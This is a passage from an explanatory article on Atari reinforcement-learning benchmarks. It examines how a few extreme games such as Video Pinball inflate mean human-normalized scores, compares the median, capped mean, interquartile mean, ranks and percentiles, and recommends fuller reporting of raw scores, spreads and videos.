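For amount of practice, a record holder may be a fairer comparison than the tester. Rainbow and GDI-H3 each trained on 38.5 days of play, or about 925 hours, which a devoted player could complete in 15 months at two hours a day. Nobody could match Agent57's 52.7 years of practice, which Fan notes is longer than Atari's games have existed.

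Fan proposes measuring learning efficiency by dividing an agent's score by its training frames. The tester reached 100% after about 432,000 frames, which by this measure is about 40 times as efficient as GDI-H3 and 12,000 times as efficient as Agent57. But the measure favors anyone who stops early. SimPLe rates almost exactly as efficient as GDI-H3, although SimPLe's median score is only 6% of the tester's level. Comparing how much practice each player needs to reach the same score would be more informative.

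After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants in the human study from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* averaged 61% of the tester's level on Freeway, 31% on Frostbite, 14% on Kangaroo and 6% on Seaquest. The tester was not one of them, so these figures give only a rough idea of how fast one person improves.

Some agents take a long time to reach even 6%. On Seaquest, the participants scored 2,626 points, while Rainbow-IQN averaged 3,078 after its first 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play. Part of the people's lead, however, comes from what they already knew, such as that a submarine needs air.

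Newer agents need much less practice in at least some games. Four of the five world-model agents that Lu and colleagues tested on Pong beat the human tester's reference score of 14.6 after less than two hours of real play, not counting their practice in simulation. A person can also think about a game between sessions, but much more slowly than a computer can generate new games to practice on.

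## How a few extreme games distort an average over the whole benchmark

Papers usually sum up an Atari agent in one number, its mean or median human-normalized score over 49 or 57 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a mean of 241.1% and a median of 93.5% for DQN on the 49 games used in 2015. DQN is therefore far better than the professional tester by the mean but slightly worse by the median.

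### What one game does to the mean

The mean adds up 49 percentages and divides the total by 49. Video Pinball, where the tester barely beat random play, therefore contributes

2,539 / 49 = 52 percentage points

Video Pinball alone accounts for more than a fifth of DQN's mean score across 49 games. Without it, the mean is 193%. Also leaving out Boxing and Breakout, the next two highest, lowers the mean to 136%. Removing Video Pinball barely changes the median, which falls from 93.5% to 93.1%.

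The same calculation for two later agents uses the percentages that Nair and colleagues list for Gorila and the raw scores that van Hasselt and colleagues list for Double DQN:

| Agent | Mean of 49 games | Video Pinball's contribution | Mean of the other 48 | Median of 49 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 241% | 52 points | 193% | 93.5% |
| Double DQN | 330% | 105 points | 230% | 114.7% |
| Gorila | 495% | 277 points | 223% | 96% |

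Gorila's mean is one and a half times Double DQN's, but without Video Pinball, Double DQN is slightly ahead. Gorila was probably a better agent than DQN, since it scored higher on 31 of the 49 games. But 89% of its gain over DQN in the mean came from Video Pinball, so a reader who saw only those two agents' means would think the improvement was much broader than it was.

Any error in Video Pinball's reference scores carries over into the benchmark mean. DQN's mean falls from 241% to 218% with the references of Toromanoff and colleagues, and to 194% with a random score of zero. If the human tester had averaged 1,000 points less on this game, DQN's mean would have been about 1,515%.

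A new run of the same method can have a similar effect. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) presents a faster implementation of DQN that averages 129,183 points on Video Pinball, three times the 2015 score, for a human-normalized score of 10,848%. Replacing the original result with this one would raise DQN's mean by 170 percentage points, even if the scores on the other 48 games stayed the same.

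### Ten games and half the variance

Other games besides Video Pinball also distort the average. Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues (2017) criticize the usual averages in an appendix to *The Reactor*, the paper that introduced the agent of that name. They say that ten "score-generous" games can typically explain more than half of the variance in apparent performance between algorithms. The ten are Assault, Asterix, Breakout, Demon Attack, Double Dunk, Gopher, Phoenix, Star Gunner, Up 'n Down and Video Pinball. In their view, comparing agents by the mean over 57 games is almost the same as comparing them on a small subset.

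The paper's results table allows a rough check. It lists raw scores for Rainbow and for a later run of DQN, and from these Rainbow's mean comes out about 1,030 percentage points higher. The ten games account for 73% of that difference, including 41% from Video Pinball alone, and the other 47 games account for 27%. This check measures the difference between two agents rather than the variance among many, but the result fits the claim well.

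The list can change between comparisons, however. In this one, James Bond and Atlantis contribute more than most of the ten listed games because Rainbow improved enormously on both. Dropping a standard set of troublesome games would not solve the problem, because the next agent may get its extreme scores on other games.

### Other summaries of the same results

Researchers have several alternatives to the mean. The following five games and two agents are invented to show how these work:

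| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5,000% | 400% | 130% | 40% | 0% |
| Agent B | 300% | 350% | 120% | 90% | 80% |

The last column of the next table shows the effect of lowering Agent A's score on Game 1 from 5,000% to 500%, a change that a different human reference could easily cause.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A with 500% on Game 1 |
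|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,114% | 188% | 214% |
| Median | 130% | 120% | 130% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 68% | 94% | 68% |
| Interquartile mean | 190% | 170% | 190% |
| Games won against the other agent | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only the mean changes in the last column. The other measures are all robust to one extreme score, but they don't all rank the same agent higher.

**The median** is the middle result, so it isn't affected by how high the best scores are or how low the worst ones are. Agent A could raise its scores on its two weakest games from 40% and 0% to 120% without changing its median. Gruslys and colleagues give the real example of Montezuma's Revenge, where scoring 2,500 points instead of zero doesn't change a median that is well above 100%, because both scores are below human level.

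**The capped mean** replaces every result above 100% with 100% and every negative result with zero, so Video Pinball can add at most about two percentage points to a 49-game mean. Agent B now leads clearly because it comes close to human level on every game. But the cap also erases real differences, since agents at 101% and 400% on Game 2 count the same.

**The interquartile mean** discards the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. With five games, it drops about one result at each end. It uses more of the data than the median does, so a small change in one middling game has less effect. It still discards the failures, including Agent A's zero. The games it averages can also differ between agents. Agent A's figure comes from Games 2, 3 and 4, while Agent B's comes from Games 1, 3 and 4, because Agent B's 350% on Game 2 is its highest result and is dropped.

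**A performance profile** is a curve that shows, for each percentage, the share of games in which an agent reaches it. Agent A reaches 50% on three of the five games, and Agent B does so on all five. Both reach 100% on three games, and only Agent A reaches 1,000%, on one game. The profile shows both strong and weak results, which no single number does. But it doesn't identify the games, and when two curves cross, as these do, it doesn't show which agent is better.

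Ranks compare agents game by game. Agent A comes first on three games and second on two, so its mean rank is 1.4, and Agent B's is 1.6. Elo, a rating system best known from chess, is calculated from the same wins and losses. Gruslys and colleagues count a win when one agent outscores another on a game. On their scale, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so Agent A's odds of 3 to 2 correspond to a lead of about 70 rating points.

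Ranks have one large advantage for a game like Video Pinball. They are calculated without a human or random score, so a poor reference can't distort them. But they ignore the size of a win, so Agent A's 130% against 120% on Game 3 counts as much as its 5,000% against 300% on Game 1. A wrong raw score can also still distort ranks, so an agent whose points disappear in a rollover can lose to a weaker one.

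Mean ranks also depend on which entries are compared. In the comparison by Gruslys and colleagues, three of the twelve entries are versions of Reactor, and adding a fourth would worsen the mean rank of every agent it beat on some games.

Whether Reactor or Rainbow comes out ahead depends on the measure. With human starts, Reactor has the higher median score, 165% against 153%, but Rainbow has the better mean rank, 4.18 against 4.58, and the higher Elo rating, 186 against 156. The paper's claim that Reactor beats all the other algorithms on every measure is true only of the version that trained on 500 million frames, two and a half times as many as Rainbow used.

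For DQN's 49 results from 2015, the measures give very different answers:

| Measure | DQN |
|---|---|
| Mean | 241% |
| Interquartile mean | 102% |
| Median | 93.5% |
| Capped mean | 72% |

All four figures are correct. The gap between 241% and 72% reflects how much DQN's scores vary between games, with 23 games above the tester's level and eight below 20%. A paper that reported only one of the four figures could describe DQN as more than twice as good as the tester or as clearly worse, depending on the figure.

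### The case for looking at the weakest games

*Agent57* argues most strongly for capped scores. It says that a general agent should do well on every game, and that the capped mean is a better measure of this because it emphasizes games below human level. It also reports percentiles, including the 5th, which is the score an agent exceeds on 95% of games.

Their results show how much this changes the comparison:

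| | Agent57 | R2D2 (Bandit) | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 117% | 76% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 0.03% |
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 54 | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median scores but ranks last on every other measure. Its score of 27,469% on Beam Rider alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games, but on Venture it did no better than random play.

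DeepMind's announcement of *Agent57* illustrates this distortion with an invented benchmark of 20 tasks. One agent scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight. A second agent scores 150% on every task. The first agent has the higher mean (240% to 150%) and the higher median (200% to 150%), although it has learned nothing on eight tasks. Its 5th percentile is 0%, while the second agent's is 150%.

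The mean score is a poor measure of how general an agent is. Agent57 needed about 5 billion frames to pass the human reference on 51 games, and did not pass it on the last game, Skiing, until 78 billion. Going from 0% to 100% on one game adds less than two percentage points to the mean, so the mean barely reflects that progress.

Low percentiles have weaknesses too. With 57 games, the 5th percentile depends on roughly the third- and fourth-lowest results, so a lucky or unlucky training run on one game can change it a lot. Some games leave little room above the human reference. On Skiing, the human score is −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play would give a human-normalized score of only 108%. A low percentile can therefore reflect a strong human reference as well as a weak agent.

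Capping scores at 100% limits how much a poor reference score can distort the average, but it doesn't correct the reference score. With the 2015 references on Video Pinball, an agent averaging 16,500 points would get 23%, and one averaging 17,300 would get the full 100%. An agent's score might vary by much more than those 800 points each time it plays.

### Fan's objection to capping

In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan objects that a capped score shows only that an agent has passed the human reference, not by how much. Agent57 ranks first by capped score, while MuZero has the higher mean and median. Fan also considers the human reference too low to justify the word "superhuman", and complains that capped scores ignore how much practice an agent needed.

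The first point is true, but it describes the cap's purpose. The complaint about practice applies to all normalized scores, as the review acknowledges. The objection to the reference score is the most serious. A cap at 100% makes the score of someone with two hours' practice the maximum, so once an agent reaches 100% on every game, the average can't show further progress. Toromanoff's team instead sets the cap at twice the world record, which leaves more room to measure progress but introduces the problems with the records.

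Fan also criticizes the mean and the median. Go-Explore ranks above Agent57 by the mean, although it fails on ordinary games such as Breakout and Boxing. The median avoids this problem, but researchers can raise it by tuning an agent for the games near the middle of its results. Fan therefore recommends reporting both. This is better than reporting one, but it isn't enough, because MuZero leads Agent57 on both measures and neither shows that MuZero failed on Venture.

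### What recent papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 do not all summarize results the same way. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* uses world records, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* and Lu and colleagues keep the tester's scores. The old reference scores are evidently still the usual choice, partly because they allow comparisons with ten years of earlier results.

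*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) takes a more useful approach and tabulates raw scores for four agents on all 57 games. Each score comes from five training runs with sticky actions and all 18 actions available. Readers can normalize these scores with any reference scores they choose, or compare the agents' raw scores directly.

The paper also averages the last three evaluations of each run. In earlier work, researchers often picked the best version of the network from any point in training and retested it, which should give higher scores, according to the paper. Its Double DQN averages 508.9 points on Amidar, while van Hasselt and colleagues reported 702.1 in 2015 after choosing the best of 50 evaluations. Several other rules also differ, so the choice of network may explain only part of the gap.

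### What a results table needs

A score of 2,539% can come from a very high agent score or from a very small gap between the human and random scores. Tables should include all three raw scores so that readers can tell which. They should also cite the sources of the human and random scores. For Video Pinball, Gruslys and colleagues use the 2015 random score with the later human score, a fourth combination beyond the three already compared.

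Papers should report scores together with the time limit, the starting positions, the use of sticky actions and any correction for rollovers, for both the human reference and the agent.

Researchers should also give the spread of the scores. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* lists a standard deviation of 16,287 points for DQN's 30 test games on Video Pinball, which makes the standard error of the average about 2,970 points, or 286 percentage points on the human-normalized scale. DQN is still well ahead of the human tester, but the error is too large to justify reporting its score as precisely as 2,539%.

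The spread in the tester's scores matters even more on this game, and the usual tables omit it. Variation between training runs needs a separate measure, because 30 games with one network can't show how often the method produces a network that plays this well.

Readers can't tell from any of these numbers how the agent earned its points. They need videos, preferably of a typical game and the best one, with the score of each. Mnih and colleagues supplied videos of Space Invaders and Breakout, and the Breakout video clearly shows DQN's tunnel. A recording of Video Pinball would have shown whether the 2015 network used the flippers.
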